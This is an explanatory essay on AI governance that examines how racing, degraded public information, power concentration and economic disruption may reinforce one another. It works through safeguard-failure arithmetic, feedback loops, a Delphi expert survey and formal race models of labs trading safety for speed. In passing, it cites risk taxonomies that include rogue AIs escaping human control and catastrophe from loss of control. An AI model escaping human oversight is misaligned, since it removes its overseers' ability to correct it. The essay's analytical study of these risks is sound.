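# How the links between AI risks complicate the design of governance

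## Four AI risks and the claim that they reinforce one another

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, contracts and company rules that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence (AI) develops and what it does. Officials often address its problems one at a time. For example, different ministries may well produce a rule on faked videos and a retraining scheme for office workers, and have little reason to consult each other. Many researchers think this is a mistake for at least four risks: competition between developers, damage to public information, concentration of power, and economic disruption. They argue that these risks reinforce one another, so a measure against one can fail because of another or make another worse.

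### The four risks

Racing means developing AI faster than one would if rivals were not also developing it. Competition can discourage developers from securing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer who slows down to secure its weights bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the safety benefit goes to society at large. A company is racing if it skips this work because a competitor is about to release, but would do it if it had no competitors.

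Information is degraded when people or institutions can no longer reliably tell what is true about matters they must decide. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, mention a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender. They worry more about volume than about any single fake, because AI systems produce plausible material much faster than people can check it, and at some point people stop trying. The extreme case is epistemic collapse, in which a society loses the shared facts it needs to make decisions together.

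Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check. Grey and Segerie count five companies in control of the foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build their products. A hospital or bank that builds on one of these models depends on its owner's terms. The count doesn't show whether regulators, customers and courts can still check those five companies.

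Economic disruption is the loss of jobs, wages or tax revenue faster than people and institutions can adjust. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents a thought experiment set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems handle even their own maintenance. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures for American companies with at least 250 staff, of which 33% were using AI in January 2026 and 42% seven months later. These figures measure adoption rather than job loss, but they give some idea of how little time there may be to adjust.

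Governance design here means choosing instruments and deciding whom they bind and who enforces them. An instrument is a single measure, such as an audit duty, a limit on speed or a tax. An audit duty could bind only the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general models, or every firm that uses such a model. A regulator could enforce it, or an insurer could make it a condition of cover. These choices are hard even when a designer considers only one risk.

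Racing makes it even harder to choose an enforcer. The *Prioritization* study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its 272 experts gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to two groups: developers of general-purpose models, and governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two could weaken together. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. It may therefore weaken the regulators that a designer of governance relies on to make up for developers' haste.

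### Three forms of the claim

Writers who call AI risks "interconnected" can mean quite different things, and a designer should find out which.

In its weak form, the claim is only that the risks share causes, meaning that one condition can raise two risks at once although neither acts on the other. For example, when the cost of producing competent text falls, propaganda and clerical work both get cheaper, which can worsen both public information and employment. A designer who accepts only this weak form can still use a separate instrument for each risk and judge each instrument by its own results, but acting on the shared cause may take less effort. Saeri and colleagues make this case for safeguards inside the model, arguing that one control at that level can in principle reduce several harms because the same system can generate disinformation and help with a cyberattack.

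Shared causes also matter for emergency planning. The Delphi panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. A catastrophic outcome meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Suppose the chance were exactly 10% for each of the 18. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be only 10%, but all 18 would happen at once. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this joint probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. An emergency plan that assumes one crisis at a time could therefore be badly wrong even if no risk affects another.

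The middle form of the claim is that one risk raises another. Two risks are linked when a change in one changes the likelihood or severity of the other. If risks are linked, it matters where a governance instrument acts. For example, if racing degrades security, a law against misusing stolen models will have a steady supply of new cases for as long as the race continues. A link can also be a risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another. A designer who looks only for mutually reinforcing harms will miss these trade-offs.

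Racing can be counted as either a shared cause of other risks or a risk linked to them. Grey and Segerie treat it as an amplifier that makes every category of risk more likely and more severe, and *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) likewise describes an arms race that amplifies misinformation and the concentration of power. Someone who governs only misinformation and the concentration of power would call racing a shared cause, but if they also have to govern racing, its effects on the other two are links between risks, which suggest racing as a place to act.

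The strong form of the claim adds feedback loops, which are chains of links that return to the risk they started from. A loop's gain is the product of the link strengths around it. The effect of a shock levels off if the gain is below 1 and keeps growing if it is 1 or above. People who hold the strong form believe that the effects of shocks will keep growing in some of these loops unless governments treat several risks together.

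That last step does not follow from the existence of a loop. Suppose, for illustration, that a loop has a gain of 1.2 and each available instrument weakens one link by a tenth. One instrument lowers the gain to 1.08, so the shock still grows. A second instrument, on another link, lowers it to 0.97 and the shock dies away, so the designer needs both. But an instrument that halved a single link would lower the gain to 0.6 on its own. The case for treating several risks together therefore depends on how much the available instruments can do and on whether a risk sits on one loop or several, both of which are usually left out of claims that everything is connected.

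### Where the claim comes from

An influential statement is that of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sort catastrophic risks by source into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks (accidents and poor safety practice inside the companies) and rogue AIs that escape human control. Only the race matches one of the four risks above. They discuss propaganda and the use of surveillance to entrench power under malicious use, and mass unemployment under the race. After treating the sources one by one, they devote a short section to the ways in which they combine. One of its examples runs as follows:

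1. Companies in a race put rapid development first.
2. One of them cuts costs by spending less on information security.
3. One of its AI systems leaks.
4. Someone with malicious intent is now more likely to have the system, and to use it for harm.

Each step in the example suggests a different policy instrument. A limit on speed would address the first step. A security standard would address the second, provided that it bound every competitor, because a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind. Criminal law applies only at the fourth step, after the model is already out.

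Each step is also open to doubt. Competition might even raise spending on security, since a company in a race has a reason to stop rivals from profiting from a stolen copy of its model. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the chain as something to imagine and attach no probabilities to it. It shows that a link is possible, but not how strong the link is.

In their next example, a feedback loop begins when a research team with poor safety practice, working in an intense race, mistakes general gains in capability for progress on safety. This speeds up development and adds to the competitive pressure, which leaves less effort for keeping the models under control. They conclude from such cases that work on existential risk, which has historically favoured targeted measures such as technical research on control, should also include broad ones. The textbook version, AISES's *Discussion of Connections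 Between Risks*, states more bluntly that "it would be a mistake to address each AI risk in isolation."

Kasirzadeh goes further towards the strong form. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down the economy, politics and social trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. In one loop she describes, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. On this view, a regulator could find each harm tolerable and still miss the danger of their accumulation. The argument shows that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves aside where the critical thresholds lie.

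Another proposed loop involves public information. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), which concerns the environmental risks of AI, generative AI makes targeted falsehoods cheap to produce, misinformation leads governments to delay or abandon oversight of the technology sector, and weak oversight helps the people who spread the falsehoods. The paper presents such loops as a reason why single interventions often fail.

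The three forms also have close counterparts outside AI. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three pathways by which crises in several global systems come to coincide: common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks between systems. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) turns these ideas into two kinds of diagram, one for chains along a timeline and one for self-amplifying cycles. Designers of AI governance can therefore borrow methods for mapping links before choosing remedies.

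### How risk catalogues separate the risks

Most people who work on AI risk first encounter it as a list. The largest is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a public database whose current version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains. Each of the four risks has a row.

| Risk | Closest row in the repository | What the row covers |
|---|---|---|
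| Racing | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states rush AI for advantage and so become likelier to release unsafe systems |
| Degraded information | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation undermines shared reality and political processes |
| Power concentration | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Groups that own or have access to powerful AI gain power and resources |
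| Economic disruption | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation removes jobs, worsens others and deepens dependence on employers |

Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture interactions between risks, but some of their definitions include them. The full wording of row 6.1 describes concentrated power leading to greater inequality, which is the subject of row 6.2. A reader who treats the rows as separate problems will miss this link.

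Checklists put this separation into practice. The repository suggests that organisations go through the 24 subdomains in design reviews and show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A firm can do this honestly without anyone asking whether its measures for one risk undermine its measures for another. The 74 frameworks address 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, so anyone who works from a single framework may miss one of two linked risks entirely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) catalogues causal pathways but analyses its risks independently, while conceding that real ones are far more interconnected. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes a similar complaint about law, arguing that the EU's AI Act interprets systemic risk too narrowly to deal with hybrids of AI and online platforms.

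Surveys that adopt the repository's risk categories also inherit its lack of information about how the risks interact. Saeri and colleagues used its 24 subdomains for their Delphi survey and acknowledge that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on risks that overlap or interact. When they asked the experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, and that from power centralization fell from 18% to 11%. The scenario assumed unspecified efforts against AI risks in general, so these figures cannot show how a measure against one of the two risks would affect the other.

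Companies tend to acknowledge the AI risks that look like their own problems. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy were among the risks that companies acknowledged most, while almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralization. A company's public silence about a risk is weak evidence that it is unaware of it, and the sample omits several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock market. Still, competitive dynamics and power centralization mainly harm people outside the firm, so a system in which each firm reports its own exposures is unlikely to reveal them.

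None of this makes lists useless. Nobody can draw a link between two risks without first giving each a stable name, and common categories make measurement possible. Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting, where British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the law required them to disclose. The list is a reasonable place to start, and what it lacks is the relationships between its rows. Someone who designs or reviews a governance measure has to supply those, by working through these questions:

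1. Which links join the four risks, and what evidence supports each one?
2. How far does competition cut safety work, according to race models and the record of the labs?
3. Where does bad information keep people from agreeing on a common rule or enforcing it?
4. Do job loss and concentrated power feed each other, as the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues?
5. Does a remedy for one risk worsen another?
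6. Is one broad measure better than several narrow ones?
7. How do the laws and proposals of 2026, including those of November, fare on these tests?
8. Which of the answers rest on evidence, and which are still open?

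## Drawing the map of links and testing each one

Each of the four risks could act on the other three, which makes twelve possible links. Someone who draws all twelve arrows has learned nothing about where to intervene. Most of the work lies in deciding which arrows to leave out, and that takes a procedure in which a proposed link can fail. For each one, the designer should:

1. Name the two risks, and which of them acts on the other.
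2. State the mechanism in one sentence.
3. Classify it as a shared cause, a direct effect, a lost capacity to respond, or a side effect of a remedy.
4. Write down what people would observe if the link did not exist.
5. Grade the evidence as a formal model, an experiment, observed conduct, an analogy or a scenario.

The mechanism should fit in one sentence because a longer one usually hides several links. "Racing causes unemployment" combines three claims: racing brings capable models to market sooner, employers therefore adopt them faster, and those employers then cut staff. Any of these could be false while the others are true. If each were 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be only about 34% likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for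 one step does not automatically support the rest.

### Types of link

A shared cause can produce the same pattern in the data as a link between two risks, so a designer has to rule it out before drawing an arrow between them.

| Type | What happens | Example | What people would see if it were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | One condition raises two risks | Cheap machine-written text increases both propaganda and clerical job losses | Both problems are just as bad in languages that AI models write poorly |
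| Direct effect | A change in one risk raises another | Developers in a race lobby for weaker rules, so their power goes unchecked | Developers with no close rival lobby just as hard |
| Lost capacity to respond | One risk weakens the institutions that contain another | Job losses cut tax revenue, and regulators lose the staff who check powerful firms | Regulators keep their staff when revenue falls |
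| Side effect of a remedy | A measure against one risk raises another | Developers agree on standards to cool a race, and use them to keep out newcomers | Newcomers enter as easily after the agreement as before |

The type of link determines where a measure can work. If job losses weaken regulators by cutting tax revenue, a legislature can fund regulators from fees on the firms they inspect, without first solving unemployment. If racing drives lobbying directly, a measure has to slow the race or limit the lobbying. If two risks share a cause, reducing one may leave the other unchanged.

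The speed at which a link acts also affects how to test it. Lawrence and colleagues explain a global crisis as slow-moving stresses combining with a fast trigger event. Race pressure would be a stress, and a rival's surprise release would be a trigger. An official who looks for the effects of a stress in one month's incident reports will probably find nothing and may wrongly delete the arrow from the map.

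### What would count against a link

The lobbying example shows why the fourth step of the procedure is worthwhile. In a written comment for the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert claimed that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. A plausible mechanism is that a developer with a close rival loses more when a rule delays it, so it spends more on weakening the rule.

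Racing gives developers a reason to lobby against rules that would slow them down, but less of a reason when the rules also slow their rivals. If racing drives the lobbying, developers should oppose rules that bind them alone more strongly than rules that bind everyone. If they oppose both equally, the cause is probably something else, such as a dislike of compliance costs. A rise in total lobbying would not show that racing is the cause, because companies also lobby more when they have more money or when legislators propose more bills. A better test would compare one company's positions on a bill of each kind in the same year.

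Evidence for a link can be of several kinds:

- A formal model shows that an effect follows from stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold.
- An experiment changes the cause and records the effect, usually in a setting much smaller and simpler than the one the designer cares about.
- Observed conduct is what companies, governments or workers actually did. Other causes have usually changed at the same time.
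- An analogy carries a finding over from another field, and is only as good as the resemblance.
- A scenario shows that a path is coherent. It gives no reason to think the path likely.

These kinds of evidence do not form a simple ranking. A formal model and an experiment on the same link are much stronger evidence together than either is alone, because the experiment can test an assumption the model needs. An expert's opinion gets the same grade as the evidence the expert relied on. The comment about lobbying came with no lobbying records, so for now it is little better than a scenario, though disclosure filings could raise its grade to observed conduct.

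Analogies need particular care because one that supports part of a claim can seem to support all of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for a gradual loss of control to AI. Automated trading had been spreading for years when the main US share indices suddenly fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The crash supports the idea that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but not that people would be unable to recover, since the market recovered almost at once.

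### A shared cause in numbers

Shared causes are easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a developer has two safeguards, testing before release and a security team, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time.

Now suppose the developer is under race pressure 20% of the time. The pressure raises each safeguard's failure rate from 2.5% to 40%.

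| | Under race pressure (20% of the time) | Otherwise (80% of the time) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard fails | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Both fail | 16% | 0.0625% | 3.25% |

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. An auditor who examined them separately would find nothing unusual. But they now fail together 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% the auditor would expect from multiplying the two rates. Adding more safeguards also helps less than it seems to. A third of the same kind would lower the chance that all three fail to about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently.

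Neither safeguard affects the other in this example. Under race pressure, each fails 40% of the time and both fail together 16% of the time, which is 40% of 40%. The joint failure rate is also the product of the separate rates when there is no pressure. The association between the failures therefore disappears within each group when the record is sorted by race pressure. If bad testing directly caused bad security, some association would remain. Sorting the record this way can help tell a shared cause from a direct effect, provided that someone has measured the pressure.

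Engineers have studied the problem in systems that rely on backups. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes models that trace joint failures to variation in a component's failure rate across operating environments. Where the rate varies, the system is less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently. If two safeguards respond to conditions in the same way, the chance that both fail is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of that rate. Here, with an average failure rate of 10%, that is 1% plus 2.25%, or 3.25%.

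The remedy is to choose safeguards that respond differently to the same conditions. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 result that programs written independently for the same task fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent. Developing the programs by diverse methods lowers the chance of joint failure, and in theory can make it lower than if the failures were independent.

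The same is true of the two safeguards. If the developer replaced its security team with a safeguard that failed 10% of the time regardless of pressure, the joint failure rate would return to 1%. If the replacement failed 2% of the time under pressure and 12% otherwise, the joint rate would be 0.4%, even though the replacement is no more reliable on average than the team. Scrutiny by competitors might behave this way, if they look harder for one another's faults when the race is close. Anyone who adds a second safeguard should therefore ask whether the pressure that defeats the first would also defeat the second. The arithmetic applies to any pair of safeguards, but how much race pressure weakens safety work is an empirical question.

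### A feedback loop in numbers

Loops are easier to overestimate. In a loop of three links with strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 (again invented), a shock that raises the first risk by one unit raises the second by 0.3 and the third by 0.12, then raises the first again by 0.06, which is the loop gain. The next time round adds only 0.0036. The total effect on the first risk settles at 1/(1 − 0.06), or about 1.06, so the loop makes the shock only about 6% worse.

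If every link were twice as strong, the gain would be eight times as large, at 0.48, and the total effect would be 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.92, nearly double the initial shock. A designer therefore learns very little from finding a loop without at least a rough idea of how strong its links are. A regulator with limited staff can reasonably ignore a weak loop.

Cutting any one link ends the loop, however strong the other two are. The gain falls to zero, and the first risk rises only by the original shock. To end the loop, a designer can therefore cut whichever link is cheapest or safest to cut, but the choice affects the other risks. In the stronger version, cutting the last link still leaves the second risk 0.6 units higher and the third 0.48 higher, whereas cutting the first link leaves both unchanged.

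Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step in a chain reduces the risk from that path, but other routes may lead to the same outcome. A designer who proposes to cut one link should therefore check the map for those routes.

A loop also takes time to amplify a shock. With a gain of 0.48, the shock grows to 1.48 times its original size after one circuit and 1.71 times after two. If a circuit takes five years, a review after three years would find almost no sign of the loop, and the reviewers could wrongly conclude that it does not exist.

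### What the Delphi study measured

The Delphi study is the largest recent attempt to have experts rank AI risks, so it is the obvious place to look for how strong the links between risks are. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. To rate severity, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no further measures and once assuming pragmatic ones.

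Without further measures, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49 on the five-point scale, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Inequality and unemployment were not in the top five, though experts still gave this category an 11% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and the loss of consensus reality, the category closest to degraded information, with 21.6%.

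None of these questions was about interactions, so the study doesn't measure how strong any link is. Racing and power centralization both rank near the top, but that isn't evidence that one raises the other.

The experts' written comments are more useful for drawing a map. One wrote that markets, democracies and international law cannot function without a shared reality, which implies that losing it would reduce society's capacity to respond. Another feared mass displacement of workers, falling tax receipts and civil unrest while a few companies gained influence. A third was sceptical about the harm from misinformation, arguing that many people already have poor sources and believe false things, which limits how much AI can add. If that is right, misinformation may have a weaker effect on other risks in places where public information is already bad. Saeri and colleagues published three to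 five comments per risk, chosen partly to represent common patterns. The comments are a good source of proposed mechanisms, but counting them would not reveal how many experts believe in a link.

A future survey could ask about links directly. For each pair of risks, experts would estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the second, then estimate it again assuming the first had already occurred. In the safeguard example, the two answers would be 10% and 32.5%. The gap would show which pairs deserve a closer look, but not whether the link is a direct effect or a shared cause. Four risks would need twelve of these conditional questions, while 24 would need 552, too many for a panel to answer, so it makes sense to start with a handful of risks.

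### What pathway models add

Pathway modelling starts from a mechanism instead of a rating. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each of six risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing their autonomy. In the flowchart, people lose paid work and can no longer afford basic necessities.

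Splitting the arrow from economic disruption to lost control into these steps shows where a measure could act. According to the paper, little can be done at the start of this path because people want capable AI for its benefits. Most measures would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their income.

The method is less useful when a step is vague. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is a destabilised environment, and the paper states that any event could be the trigger. It is hard to imagine an observation that would count against such a step. The paper also models only one scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities, so its flowcharts are scenario evidence, even where the individual steps are carefully argued. For risks with feedback loops, the paper recommends a different technique, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers use to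 look for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working as intended.

### How a map goes wrong

The most common mistake is to connect every risk to every other. It is easy to imagine how any AI risk might affect any other, and each arrow seems harmless on its own. But twelve arrows among four risks produce twenty different loops, and no one can design a measure around that many. It is better to leave a cell blank until someone has stated a mechanism and a way to show that it is absent. Links that rest only on a scenario can be drawn as dotted lines, to remind people to look for evidence.

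A second mistake is to count the same harm twice. In the Delphi study, one expert cited suicides after conversations with chatbots as harm from competitive dynamics, because competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. Another counted suicides under the loss of human agency. Both attributions may be reasonable, but a designer who added the two risks together would count some deaths twice. Another expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. That rating already includes part of the risk from racing, so an arrow from governance failure to racing would add that part again. To avoid this, a map-maker can record each harm under the risk that directly causes it and use arrows to show the earlier causes.

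Giving each arrow a coefficient and using a matrix to compute which risk matters most would suggest more precision than the map has. A coefficient of 0.3 means that a one-unit rise in one risk produces a 0.3-unit rise in another, but there is no agreed unit of racing or of epistemic collapse. If someone measured racing in units half as large, the coefficient on every arrow out of racing would halve and the coefficient on every arrow into it would double. The gain of a loop through racing would stay the same because these changes cancel, but any ranking of individual links would depend on the choice of unit. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same difficulty when they define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They write it as a subtraction but warn that it is only conceptual shorthand, because neither quantity has an agreed measure.

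Small errors in the coefficients can also matter a great deal. If each link in the first loop above could be half or double its stated strength, the total effect of a shock could be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.92 times its original size. Errors matter much more near a gain of 1, where a gain of 0.90 multiplies a shock by 10 and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, and nobody can estimate the links between AI risks to within 5%.

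Even a carefully built number can be misread. One of the Delphi experts pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, their lost pay would roughly reach the study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe, and that this could happen in a future that went well overall. The top five severity scores differ by only 0.05 points, and the intervals around the chances of catastrophe overlap heavily (12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization). Saeri and colleagues publish these intervals and caution that the figures summarise belief, not measured frequencies. A matrix of link strengths deserves at least as much caution. Unless its makers explain where each coefficient came from, what its units are and how wrong it could be, nobody should calculate with its numbers, and the matrix is useful only as a list of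 links that somebody thought worth considering.

Three labels are enough to rate a link for most purposes: negligible, noticeable and strong. A designer can then ask whether the choice of measure would change if a link's label moved up or down by one. If not, the designer doesn't need a better estimate.

### Whether "everything is connected" can be tested

A sceptic may object that nothing could refute the claimed links between AI risks. If public information gets worse during an AI race, people who believe in the links will count this as confirmation. If it gets better, they can say that the effect is delayed or that another link has hidden it. A theory that fits every outcome can't help policymakers choose between limiting the speed of AI development and requiring audits.

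*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers one defence. It argues that AI systems increasingly show features of complex systems, including feedback loops, cascades and rare extreme events, and that policymakers can prepare for these patterns because researchers have studied them elsewhere. This is a good reason to look for loops, but it does not show that one exists between any two particular risks, so it does not really answer the sceptic.

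It is better to give up the general claim that everything is connected, because a governance designer does not need it and no finding could disprove it. A map with four arrows and eight blanks contains twelve separate claims, each of which can turn out to be wrong. If the map has an arrow from racing to lobbying, a critic can check whether developers without close rivals lobby just as hard. If it has no arrow from job losses to public information, a critic can look for towns where local news coverage collapsed after large layoffs. Such findings would change the map, and perhaps the choice of measure.

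The reply works less well for events that would happen only once. No one can compare many societies that have lost their shared facts to AI with many that have not, and the evidence would arrive too late to use. But even a unique event usually has earlier stages. Someone who believes that degraded information will make common rules impossible should be able to name something that would happen first, such as officials disputing the basic facts of an AI accident after investigators had established them. If they cannot, the link may still justify some inexpensive monitoring, but it should not be the main argument for a measure that is costly or makes another risk worse.

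## Estimating how far competition cuts safety work

Most accounts assume that racing worsens other AI risks mainly by making developers less careful. If competition barely affects safety work, policymakers can regulate security and testing directly without trying to change the race itself. If the effect is large, rules on security and testing will face constant pressure from companies that fall behind by following them. Two formal models, an experiment and the labs' conduct in 2026 bear on the size of the effect.

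Safety investment includes money, computing power, staff and time, so competition can reduce it in two ways, each of which needs its own estimate. A lab may do less safety work each month, or it may do the same amount each month but have fewer months before dangerous systems arrive.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that skimp on safety to get ahead in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

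A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, e, is 0 when the team doesn't care who wins and 1 when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case without the algebra, which is short:

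1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. A rival that does this wins the race and gets about s − D, the chance that its less safe AI works.
3. A rival that stays behind gets (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. If it is any safer, the rival has a reason to cut corners and pass it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula in its restatement of the model.

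With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that level of safety, the rival would get 0.2 whether it overtook the leader or lost, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the rival would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by losing, so it would do better to overtake.

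More teams make things worse here because they tend to narrow the lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge also hurts. With two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance is 50%. (Secrecy is not always helpful: Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.)

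The formula suggests that a race becomes safer if the lead widens or losing becomes less painful. Bova and colleagues study the second option. Under a windfall clause, companies commit to donate a share of extremely large profits from AI. Suppose they pledge half, and regard money going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain safety of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

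These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody can measure a lab's lead in units of safety, and some safety work may speed a company up, for example by making its product more reliable. But the incentive to cut corners also appears outside this model. Bova and colleagues recount that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compared AI with other industries and expected that competition law alone would not stop companies from skimping on costly safety standards.

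### Why racing labs refuse to wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint dated November, models the loss of time. In the model, labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

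Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more of this knowledge, but also spends longer at that level, exposed to its dangers. Gan measures the net benefit of one more month of delay as a cut in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A lab accepts the month only if the cut is big enough. Gan breaks this minimum into three parts:

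1. **Discounting.** A company prefers profits now to profits later. At 3% a year, a month's delay costs it 0.25%, so the delay has to cut hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, nothing else counts, because no lab gains on another.
2. **Ignored hazard.** When there are three equal labs, two thirds of what a catastrophe would destroy belongs to the others. A lab that looks after only itself counts a third of the harm its speed adds. A month of delay must therefore cut hazard three times as much before the lab accepts it, which raises the minimum to 0.75.
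3. **The prize for arriving first.** Gan assumes that half of the industry's final value goes to a single winner, and that a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. Each month saved is then worth another 2.5% to a lab. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, this adds 7.5 to the minimum.

The total is about 8.3, or 33 times what a common rule would require. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cut of that size would raise the chance of avoiding one from 25% to about 27%. A racing lab rejects any month of delay with a smaller benefit.

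| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Safety research receives 5% of computing power in every row, so the race does not cut its share. But the race leaves labs about a quarter of the time they would have under the common rule, and in this model a quarter of the safety knowledge. Gan cannot show whether competition would also shrink safety's share, because a lab's payoff does not include revenue from customers. A lab free to choose in the model would therefore move computing power from customers to safety.

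The common rule in the third row comes close to a ban on capability research. The labs still finish in 69 months because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it by almost 2,900. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips while the labs did almost no capability research. A legislature would probably be more likely to pass the 12-month version, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

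### What slows the race in Gan's model

Gan finds that extra labs speed up the race. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three would devote 50%, and four or five would devote the maximum of 95%. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan assumes here that labs moving at a given speed create the same total hazard however many there are. If each additional lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

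Publication has a surprisingly large effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so no lab could win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and in the model this leads each lab to take into account all the hazard its work adds. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since in practice labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also counts only catastrophe from loss of control, so it leaves out the harm that criminals might do with published findings.

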